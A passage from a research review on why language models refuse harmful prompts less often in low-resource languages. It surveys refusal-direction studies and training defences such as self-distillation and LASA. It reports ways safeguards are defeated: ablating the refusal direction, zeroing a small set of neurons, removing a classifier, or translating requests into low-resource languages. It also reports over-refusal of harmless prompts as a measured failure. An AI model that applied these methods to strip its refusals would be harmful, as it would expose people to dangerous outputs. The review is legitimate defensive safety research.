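where dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. A prompt x with activations h(x) then has the score

s(x) = h(x) · v.

This score, the prompt's projection on v, comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and harmful English prompts averaged (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average harmless one scores 1.4. Suppose also that scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the model refuses every prompt that scores above 4, it refuses 99% of the harmful prompts and under 1% of the harmless ones.

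In a low-resource language, the averages might be (3, 2) for harmful prompts and (2, −1) for harmless ones, which score 3.4 and 0.4 on the English direction. A cut-off at 2 would still sort over 90% of each group correctly. But most harmful prompts now score below the refusal threshold of 4, so the model refuses only 27% of them. This is a failure to act on harm, because if the model failed to recognize it, the two groups would have nearly the same scores and no cut-off would separate them.

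A score might accompany refusal without causing it, so Arditi and colleagues also changed the activations. They removed the direction by replacing each activation h with h − (h · v)v at every layer. The 13 chat models they tested, with up to 72 billion parameters, then answered many harmful instructions that they had refused. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked about the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

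Since chat models refuse most harmful English prompts and answer most harmless ones, this direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a separate direction for each. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction could make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. Most studies of other languages use Arditi and colleagues' formula, but some call the result a refusal direction and others a harmfulness direction.

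### A direction that many languages share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the English direction also controls refusal in other languages. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, combines harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar sets with harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They translated all the prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate.

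Removing the English direction made models answer far more harmful prompts in all the languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, fits this pattern less well. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B lowered its compliance to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

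Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which is a failure of recognition. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, this is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to prompts in the same group and b is the average distance to prompts in the other group. An average near 1 means two compact groups far apart, and an average near 0 means that they overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese.

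But the score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than for German, even though the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. By this measure, poor separation does not predict which languages a model fails in.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Silhouette scores tracked refusal more closely here, falling from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.1 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. The model complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%, so a strong enough signal could still produce many refusals in all three languages.

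Directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik were much weaker. Removing the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6%, and removing the Tajik one raised it only to 33%. A language in which the model rarely refuses may provide little information about refusal. The main test used layer 30, but Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. Measuring a single layer can therefore miss a signal in other layers.

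### Harmful prompts that score too low

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) challenge the explanation that models fail to recognize harm. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested the three models Wang and colleagues had examined most closely. They assigned languages to resource tiers by their share of Common Crawl, using Deng and colleagues' cut-offs. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts.

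| Refusal rate | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

On average, the models still refused harmful prompts in low-resource languages more than four times as often as harmless ones. But in some cases, a model refused harmful prompts no more often than harmless ones. In Amharic, for example, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones.

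GPT-4o-mini classified each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. In an audit of 600 replies in the low-resource languages, its labels matched human labels 92.5% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.787). In 32 of the 45 disagreements, only GPT-4o-mini labeled the reply a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably slightly lower than the reported ones. It was also instructed to label garbled replies as non-refusals, so not every non-refusal in the table is a harmful answer.

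Aziz and colleagues computed one direction in each model's activations from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at the most effective layer reduced the refusal rate for harmful prompts in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

They then used the same direction to score prompts in the other languages. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For most languages it was above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above 0.5. The AUC was often high even in languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as in the two-number example, where the AUC is 0.98 and the refusal rate is 27%. Adding the direction restored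 many refusals, and low-resource languages needed more of it.

This is consistent with the low silhouette scores, because AUC and silhouette score can differ widely on the same activations. Suppose the activations have 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the group means differ by 4 along only one of them. The AUC along that dimension is 0.998, but the silhouette score is only about 0.07, because most of the distance between points comes from random variation in the other 49 dimensions. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful prompts their models answered lay between the harmful and harmless groups, which is where prompts with lowered scores should be.

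Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete lack of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. That conclusion is well supported, but the paper's title goes further than the evidence. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, an AUC of 0.85 means that even the best cut-off misclassifies about 23% of the prompts in each group. Weaker recognition could therefore explain part of the problem.

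The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different English datasets, so they differ in topic and phrasing as well as harm. A model that recognized only a few words of a harmful Khmer request might score it higher than an everyday instruction.

### Adjusting the scores

If the signal is present but too weak, it should be possible to strengthen it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses ten directions derived from the high-resource languages to label each prompt harmful or harmless. They trained it on high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. Their method adds a fixed amount of the harmfulness direction to the activations at one layer when the classifier labels a prompt harmful, and removes that direction when it labels the prompt harmless.

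The table compares the new method with CAST and AdaSteer, two earlier methods that also change activations depending on the prompt. It reports refusal selectivity, which is the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused, averaged over the six low-resource languages. All three methods used the same training data.

| Refusal selectivity | No intervention | Aziz and colleagues' method | CAST | AdaSteer |
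|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 42.4 | 15.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 79.6 | 63.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 41.5 | 22.5 | 1.3 |
| Average | 34.0 | 54.5 | 33.6 | 6.8 |

The new method refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones. It is most useful to compare it with no intervention, since CAST barely changed the average and AdaSteer made it much worse. AdaSteer's score of 6.8 is partly due to the substitute data, since it averaged about 29 with the data its developers released.

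Without the target-language examples, selectivity still rose to 38.6 for Qwen and 75.6 for Gemma, but fell to 19.0 for Llama. Llama's scores therefore needed recalibrating for each language. On IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and related languages that includes locally written requests, the method raised the share of harmful prompts refused by 44 to 74 percentage points, depending on the model.

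The evidence that the method preserves other abilities is weak. Accuracy on a translated version of the MMLU exam hardly changed, but it started at only 23% to 35%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so accuracy could not have fallen much even if the method had damaged those abilities.

The remaining failures differed between models. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still did not refuse, the classifier had labeled 94% as harmless. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly labeled 68% as harmful, but adding the direction did not produce a refusal. Llama's failures were split about equally between these two types.

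Qwen's results are most striking in Amharic, where the classifier identified 84% of the harmful prompts, but 52% of all harmful prompts were identified and still not refused. This looks like a failure to act, but Qwen may also have understood too little Amharic to write a coherent refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages.

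### Almost no English signal in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reported a much bleaker result in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026). They translated Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that models should decline to answer, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question adapted to the local culture.

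The researchers measured how much of the English signal remains in each language. Write r_en for the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English, before scaling it to length 1, and r_ℓ for the same difference in language ℓ. The retained signal is

(r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en).

In the two-number example, the differences are (3, 4) in English and (1, 3) in the low-resource language. The retained signal is (3 × 1 + 4 × 3) / 25, or 60%. The actual figures for literal translations, measured at layer 16, were far lower:

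| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. A negative value means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. The culturally adapted questions gave similar results.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models understand these questions without connecting them to their safety mechanisms, which would be a failure to act. They point out that within each language, the difference vectors for the literal and adapted versions point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 out of a maximum of 1. But both calculations subtract the same average for safe prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts appears in both vectors. This shared component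 could make the similarity high even if the harm components of the two versions were unrelated. For example, if the harm components have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the shared component has length 5 and is at right angles to both, the cosine similarity is 25/26, or about 0.96.

This is a real concern because the safe prompts came from different sources. The English ones came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a parallel English-Twi corpus, and the others from instruction datasets. The measured difference in Twi therefore includes whatever distinguishes Do-Not-Answer questions from text in a translation corpus. Some Do-Not-Answer questions are also mild, such as whether a business can sue a competitor for defaming it online.

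The study did not alter any activations, so it cannot show whether a stronger signal would have led to refusal. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried this in several African languages, including Hausa and Swahili. The method takes a direction from English prompts and replaces h with

h + max(0, α − s)v,

which raises every score below a chosen level α to exactly α. In Llama-3.1-70B, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Hausa, Igbo, Igala and Yoruba, but Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless prompts in that model. In the smaller Llama-3-8B, the same method caused at least 98% of harmless prompts in these languages to draw a refusal.

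This over-refusal is unsurprising because the method gives the same score to all prompts that start below α, whether harmful or harmless. It tests whether the signal can trigger refusal, not whether the model recognized the harm. In Igala, however, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 49 points, while the model refused only 6% of harmless ones. Other parts of the activations may therefore still have distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

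Faruna's refusal counts should be treated with caution, since many of the smaller models' "refusals" only expressed uncertainty about the language. Faruna's baseline also differs sharply from that of Aziz and colleagues. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic prompts in Faruna's study and 82.5% in theirs.

### Why the results differ

The three main studies measured different things:

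| | Wang and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Separation across all dimensions | Separation along a shared direction | Size of the difference along the English direction |
| Low-resource languages | Yoruba | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili |
| Source of harmless prompts | One English set, translated | One English set, translated | Different datasets |
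| Layer | Chosen for each model | Chosen for each model | Layer 16 in each model |
| Changed the activations | Yes | Yes | No |

A small retained signal can still separate the groups well, because the AUC depends on the gap between them relative to the spread of their scores, not relative to the gap in English. But this does not fully reconcile the results of Aziz and colleagues with those of Oppong and colleagues. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.85 requires a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. If that gap is only 10% of the English one, the English gap must be about 15 of the same standard deviations. That seems unlikely, since a gap of 4 already separates the groups almost perfectly.

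The negative values are even harder to reconcile. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in Amharic and Swahili. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones in three of these four model-language pairs, while Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored reliably higher in every low-resource language.

The choice of layer is unlikely to explain the conflict for Qwen, because Aziz and colleagues used layer 15 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. It could matter more for Llama, where they used layers 10 and 16, respectively. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that safety signals in three models were concentrated in late layers and appeared in an order that differed between models, so one fixed layer is a poor basis for comparing them. The most likely explanation for the conflict is the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues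 translated the same harmless prompts into every language, which keeps the comparison with English fair even if topic inflates the apparent separation.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, 2026) came closer to isolating harm. They rewrote each of 385 harmful AdvBench prompts as a harmless one with similar wording and length, then translated both versions into 17 languages. For each language, they trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model. This tests whether the activations contain information about harm in any direction, not just the English direction.

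The AUC was at least 0.85 in languages ranging from high-resource to fairly low-resource. These included Swahili, even though Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful prompts in that language. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models. Ifebi and colleagues classify most failures as mixed, meaning that some information about harm is present but too little of it reaches the refusal direction.

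The evidence therefore suggests that the model recognizes harm in Swahili but fails to act on it, and that it at least partly fails to recognize harm in Yoruba and Zulu. Yoruba's better separation in Aziz and colleagues' study may partly reflect differences in topic, which the matched prompts mostly remove. The question remains open for Twi and Hausa because the comparison with unrelated safe prompts is flawed.

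### An experiment that could decide

A better test would use matched prompts and change the scores of harmful and harmless prompts equally. Native speakers could write pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful, in English and in languages such as Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Researchers would ask the model to restate each request and keep only the pairs it understood. They would then add the same amount of the English direction to every prompt in a language and measure how often the model refuses the harmful prompts and the harmless ones.

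In the two-number example, harmful prompts in the low-resource language score 3.4 on average and harmless ones 0.4, and the model refuses prompts that score above 4. Adding 2 to every score raises refusals of harmful prompts from 27% to 92%, but refusals of harmless ones only to about 5%. We would expect this result if the model recognizes the harm but fails to act on it. If the model does not recognize the harm, both groups might average 1.5. Raising refusals of harmful prompts to 92% would then require adding 3.9 to every score, and the model would also refuse 92% of harmless prompts.

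Aziz and colleagues nearly ran this test when they added different amounts of their direction, but they reported only how refusals of harmful prompts changed. Their main method treats harmful and harmless prompts differently, so part of its selectivity comes from the classifier's training rather than from how the model uses the signal.

Researchers should also repeat the test at several layers and with the separate harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues identified. If harmful requests in Swahili score high on harmfulness but low on refusal, the model is failing to connect harmfulness to refusal. If they score low on both, the problem begins earlier, in how the model represents the request. Only developers can run this test on the strongest hosted models, because outsiders cannot access the models' activations.

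## Training safeguards that carry across languages

If a model detects that a Swahili request is harmful but doesn't refuse it, a modest change in training might be enough to make it refuse. Aziz and colleagues steer the model's activations every time it runs, whereas the methods in this section change its parameters. The most informative test of these methods is whether refusals also improve in languages left out of the new training.

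### Translated safety data

One remedy is to translate safety examples into each language and fine-tune the model on them. Deng and colleagues made ChatGPT safer this way, but in Shen and colleagues' experiment low-resource languages benefited much less than high-resource ones.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having GPT-4o write replies to its training requests would cost $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference methods such as DPO, which need an unsafe reply as well as a safe one. A developer could easily pay this for a few languages, so money is not the main obstacle, although checks by native speakers would add to the cost.

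High-quality training replies are harder to obtain. When Qin and colleagues had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B write the replies instead of GPT-4o, most of the benefit of supervised fine-tuning disappeared. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe or garbled replies to 22.08% of harmful requests across ten languages. That rate fell to 19.00% after training on GPT-4o's replies, but only to 21.45% after training on Qwen3-32B's.

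Lemofouet and colleagues describe similar results in their review. Paul and colleagues found that 40,000 filtered translated examples in Hindi worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained multilingual models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Removing those examples made the increase smaller. Upadhayay and Behzadan found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on a new language can weaken its refusals, even if all the data are harmless.

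### Matching the strength of refusal in English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, still use translated examples but take the strength of the training signal from English. They start from the "reward gap", which measures how strongly a model prefers a safe reply y⁺ to an unsafe reply y⁻:

RG = log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in a reply. Dividing by length matters because unsafe replies tend to be longer.

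In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. In English, a typical token of the safe reply was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe reply, but in Swahili it was only 1.05 times as probable. The model failed on 9% of the same requests in English and 57% in Swahili.

MPO (multilingual reward gap optimization) trains the model to minimize

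(β · RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h₀‖².

The first term moves the gap in the target language towards the original model's gap for the same example in English, with β as a scaling factor. The second term penalizes any difference between the model's activations for the English request, h, and those of the original model, h₀. DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two replies even when the translations are poor, whereas MPO stops changing the gap once it reaches its target. This may explain why MPO performed better with poor translations in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

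Training used only 100 examples, each in English and six other languages. Llama-3.1-8B's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 31.91% to 5.98%, compared with 14.65% for DPO on the same data. The rate fell from 49.52% to 12.38% in Bengali, from 37.78% to 10.79% in Swahili, and from 18.10% to 1.59% on requests that mix several languages. Average accuracy on a translated exam in the six languages barely changed, from 45.35% to 44.67%.

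The target has to come from a language in which the model already refuses well. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap as the target instead, the average failure rate rose to 44.50%. Not dividing by length had a similar effect.

Zhao and colleagues tested safety only in languages that were also in the training data, so their results show that MPO uses translated data well but don't show whether its effects extend to new languages.

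### The model's own behavior in English as teacher

Qin and colleagues' method, multilingual self-distillation, needs no example replies. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both start as the same model. The student gets a harmful request only in, say, Bengali, while the teacher also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.

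This extra information makes a large difference even before any training. Llama-3-8B failed on 21.21% of MultiJail requests across ten languages, but on only 3.75% when it had the teacher's prompt. Training aims to make the model behave this way without the prompt, by minimizing

L(θ) = E[(1/T) Σₜ w̃ₜ · KL(p_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p₀(· | x, x*, C, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))].

The terms are as follows:

- x is the request in the target language, x* is the same request in English, and C is the instruction to reason in English.
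- p_θ is the student, whose parameters θ change during training. p₀ is the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model.
- y₁, …, y_T is a reply of T tokens. In the "on-policy" version the student writes it, and in the "off-policy" version the teacher does.
- The KL divergence is between the two models' predictions for the next token, given the same reply so far.
- w̃ₜ is a weight that makes some tokens count more than others.
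- E averages over requests, target languages and replies.

The weight depends on how sure the teacher is and how much the student disagrees. If y*ₜ is the teacher's likeliest next token, the weight before scaling is

wₜ = (1 − Hₜ / log 32) · (1 − p_θ(y*ₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Hₜ is the entropy of the teacher's predictions over its 32 most likely tokens. It is 0 when the teacher assigns all probability to one token and log 32 when all 32 are equally likely. The normalized weight w̃ₜ is wₜ divided by its average over the reply.

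Suppose the teacher's certainty makes the first factor 0.9. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the student gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on points where the teacher is confident in a token that the student considers unlikely, such as the start of a refusal. The weighting is a refinement, since the on-policy version lowered Llama-3-8B's failure rate to 3.33% without it and 2.03% with it.

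The on-policy version may also help with shallow safety alignment. A student that answers harmful requests in Bengali will often begin a harmful answer, and the student then learns from the teacher's predictions how to continue from there. Recovery-example training likewise teaches a model to refuse partway through an answer.

Qin and colleagues trained models on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in those languages and six others. The table shows Llama-3-8B's failure rates on MultiJail, including for two low-resource languages left out of training, and its accuracy on a multilingual exam.

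| Training | Ten languages | Swahili (left out) | Javanese (left out) | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.21% | 69.52% | 39.37% | 48.17% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.48% | 50.79% | 6.35% | 17.65% |
| DPO | 8.44% | 53.33% | 6.67% | 41.53% |
| MPO | 11.84% | 14.92% | 22.22% | 47.87% |
| Self-distillation, off-policy | 2.92% | 6.03% | 11.11% | 46.57% |
| Self-distillation, on-policy | 2.03% | 4.13% | 5.08% | 48.16% |

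The safety gains from supervised fine-tuning and DPO carried over well to Javanese but poorly to Swahili, while those from on-policy self-distillation carried over to both. Supervised fine-tuning also pushed exam accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the model stopped answering in the expected format. Self-distillation also greatly reduced failures on a second set of requests, and this result held when GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 were the judges.

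The result for Qwen3-8B in Swahili is less clear. On-policy training lowered its failure rate from 94.92% to 67.62%, and nearly all the remaining failures were garbled replies, with 6.67% unsafe. Qin and colleagues show an example in which the trained model's English reasoning identifies the request as harmful, but its Swahili reply is nonsense. They do not report how much of the original 94.92% was garbled and how much was unsafe, so it is unclear how many harmful answers the training prevented.

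Self-distillation takes more computing than competing methods. One pass through the data with Llama-3-8B takes 2.1 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.35 hours for DPO. With 30 minutes of training each, however, self-distillation reached a failure rate of 2.69%, compared with 11.09% for DPO. It also requires accurate translations of the requests and a model that already refuses reliably in English. The teacher has to work out the refusal itself. When Qin and colleagues gave it a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and instruction, the student's failure rate was 11.55% and its exam accuracy fell to 18.58%.

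### Aligning where meaning outweighs language

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, look for the place in a model where translations of the same request are most alike. At each layer, they compute two silhouette scores, the measure of separation that Wang and colleagues used for harmful and harmless prompts. One score groups the activations by request and the other by language. The chosen layer is

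l* = argmaxₗ [S_request(l) − S_language(l)],

the one where grouping by request wins by the largest margin. In the seven models they examined, it lay between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. Earlier and later layers mostly grouped prompts by language.

LASA (language-agnostic semantic alignment) then trains a small classifier to label requests harmful or harmless from the activations at that layer. If the classifier labels a request harmful, LASA adds a short note before the reply saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Finally, LASA trains the model on safe and unsafe replies with these notes in place, using KTO, a preference method that learns from individual replies labeled good or bad.

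The note acts much like a refusal prefill, which made even base models nearly safe in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The classifier's classification is mainly what has to carry over to a new language, since the model can already continue a refusal.

Yang and colleagues trained every method only on English, Chinese and Korean. The table gives the share of MultiJail requests that received an unsafe reply, with the average over ten languages.

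| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 46% | 12.5% | 56% |
| KTO alone | 3.4% | 19% | 7.8% | 57% |
| MPO | 5.3% | 28% | 8.1% | 46% |
| LASA | 1.7% | 8% | 2.5% | 13% |

LASA adds the classifier and the note to KTO, so KTO alone is the closest comparison. On Qwen, KTO had no effect in Swahili, while LASA removed most of the unsafe replies. On Llama, moving the classifier from the chosen layer to the last layer raised the average unsafe rate over two benchmarks from 2.8% to 8.0%.

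However, the Swahili figures rely on verdicts from GPT-4o, which is a weak judge in that language. People checked 200 of its verdicts and found 96.5% correct overall but only 80% correct in Swahili. Errors at that rate could change the figures a good deal but are unlikely to explain a drop from 56% to 13%.

LASA also kept the average unsafe rate at around 4% in Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed the same or rose slightly.

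The classifier does worse when a request only hints at harm. Yang and colleagues tested this with requests that replaced words with emoji. LASA lowered the unsafe rate from 29% to 3% when the emoji stood directly for the missing words, but only from 33% to 11% when the meaning was indirect. ORPO, another preference method, reached 4% on the indirect requests. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also remove the classifier, just as they could remove an external filter.

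### Training a small set of shared neurons

Other methods try to find the parts of a model responsible for refusal and change only those. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, work with individual "neurons", meaning single numbers in the output of a layer's feed-forward network. In each of six languages, they rank neurons by how much more strongly each responds to harmful prompts than to safe ones, and keep the top 5,000. The neurons on all six lists form the safety kernel, about 0.12% of those examined in Qwen3-8B and 0.15% in Llama-3.1-8B.

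Setting the outputs of the kernel's neurons to zero raised Qwen3-8B's attack success rate on MultiJail from 16.40% to 69.05%. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 17.57%. This suggests that the kernel matters for refusal, but random neurons are a weak control. A stronger one would be neurons that respond just as strongly to some other feature of a prompt.

Xie and colleagues then fine-tune the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them. Their version computes a layer's output from its input u as

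Wu + M ⊙ (α/r)BAu,

where α/r is a scaling factor and ⊙ multiplies number by number. M contains a 1 for each neuron in the kernel and a 0 for every other, so training can change only the kernel's outputs.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | MMLU exam | MGSM mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.51% | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 4.71% | 65.9% | 38.1% |
| LoRA on the kernel | 5.30% | 67.0% | 46.1% |
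| LoRA on neurons from any of the six lists | 4.87% | 67.2% | 46.2% |

Limiting the update preserved the model's mathematical ability but sacrificed a little safety. Training every neuron that appeared on any of the six lists worked slightly better than training only the shared ones. The benefit may therefore come from restricting training to safety-related neurons, whether or not the languages share them.

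The paper also reports that the method beats MPO by 4.35% to 5.08% on four MultiJail languages. That comparison is unreliable because the two sets of results probably come from different test setups. The MPO rates are identical to those in Zhao and colleagues' paper, but the rates for the same model before training differ. In Bengali, for example, the rate is 65.71% in this paper and 49.52% in Zhao and colleagues'.

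Lemofouet and colleagues describe related methods that need little or no training. Liang and colleagues compute a direct edit to a sparse set of weights, and Shin and Hwang transplant layers from a safety-trained model into one specialized in a low-resource language. Both report fewer harmful answers with little loss of general ability. Attackers can also benefit from having to change only a small part of a model. In their own experiment, Xie and colleagues found that someone with access to the parameters can undo most refusals by switching off about a thousandth of the neurons examined.

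### What the tests cover

| Method | Languages in the new training | Tested languages left out | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPO | English and six others, including Bengali and Swahili | None | 9 billion |
| Self-distillation | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | Six, including Swahili and Javanese | 8 billion |
| LASA | English, Chinese, Korean | Seven, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali | 32 billion |
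| Safety Kernel | "Multiple languages" | Five left out of the search for neurons, including Javanese | 9 billion |

In the Safety Kernel test, attack success in the five languages fell from 18.67% to 4.76% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.41% to 8.95% for Qwen3-8B. These languages were not used to choose the neurons, but they may have been in the fine-tuning data, so this is weaker evidence than the tests of self-distillation and LASA provide.

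None of the four studies tested an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defense and searches for requests that get past it. The mixed-language and emoji requests were fixed sets. Only LASA tested models with more than ten billion parameters. The strongest hosted models are larger still, and their language gap is already much smaller.

The published results also provide little evidence about over-refusal. Exams and mathematics problems do not sound dangerous, so a model could keep its scores on them while refusing many legitimate questions about medicines or crime in Swahili. The risk is greatest for methods that train only on harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues' selectivity measure would detect this over-refusal.

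### What success on unseen languages would imply

After safety training in four languages other than Swahili, Llama-3-8B had a failure rate in Swahili of 53.33% with DPO and 4.13% with on-policy self-distillation. This suggests that mismatched generalization, in which safety training does not extend to inputs its data did not cover, results from particular training methods and is not an unavoidable result of having too few languages in the data.

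These results also fit the evidence that models often recognize harm in Swahili without acting on it. The teacher in self-distillation and the classifier in LASA both rely on knowledge the model already has. Training connects that knowledge to refusal, but neither method can supply knowledge the model lacks. Yang and colleagues found that their classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with a model's exam score in the language and then leveled off, as expected if understanding sets the limit.

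Swahili and Javanese were "unseen" only in the sense that the new training left them out. Both languages were in the models' pretraining data and may have been in the original safety training too. Apart from language, the harmful requests in the tests also resembled those in the new training.

A harder test would use languages such as Yoruba and Zulu, where part of the problem seems to be that models fail to recognize harm. It would also include matched harmless requests to detect over-refusal. If self-distillation or LASA still worked in these languages, developers could teach refusal in a handful of languages and expect it to spread widely. If both failed, developers would first have to add more pretraining text in the languages where they failed.
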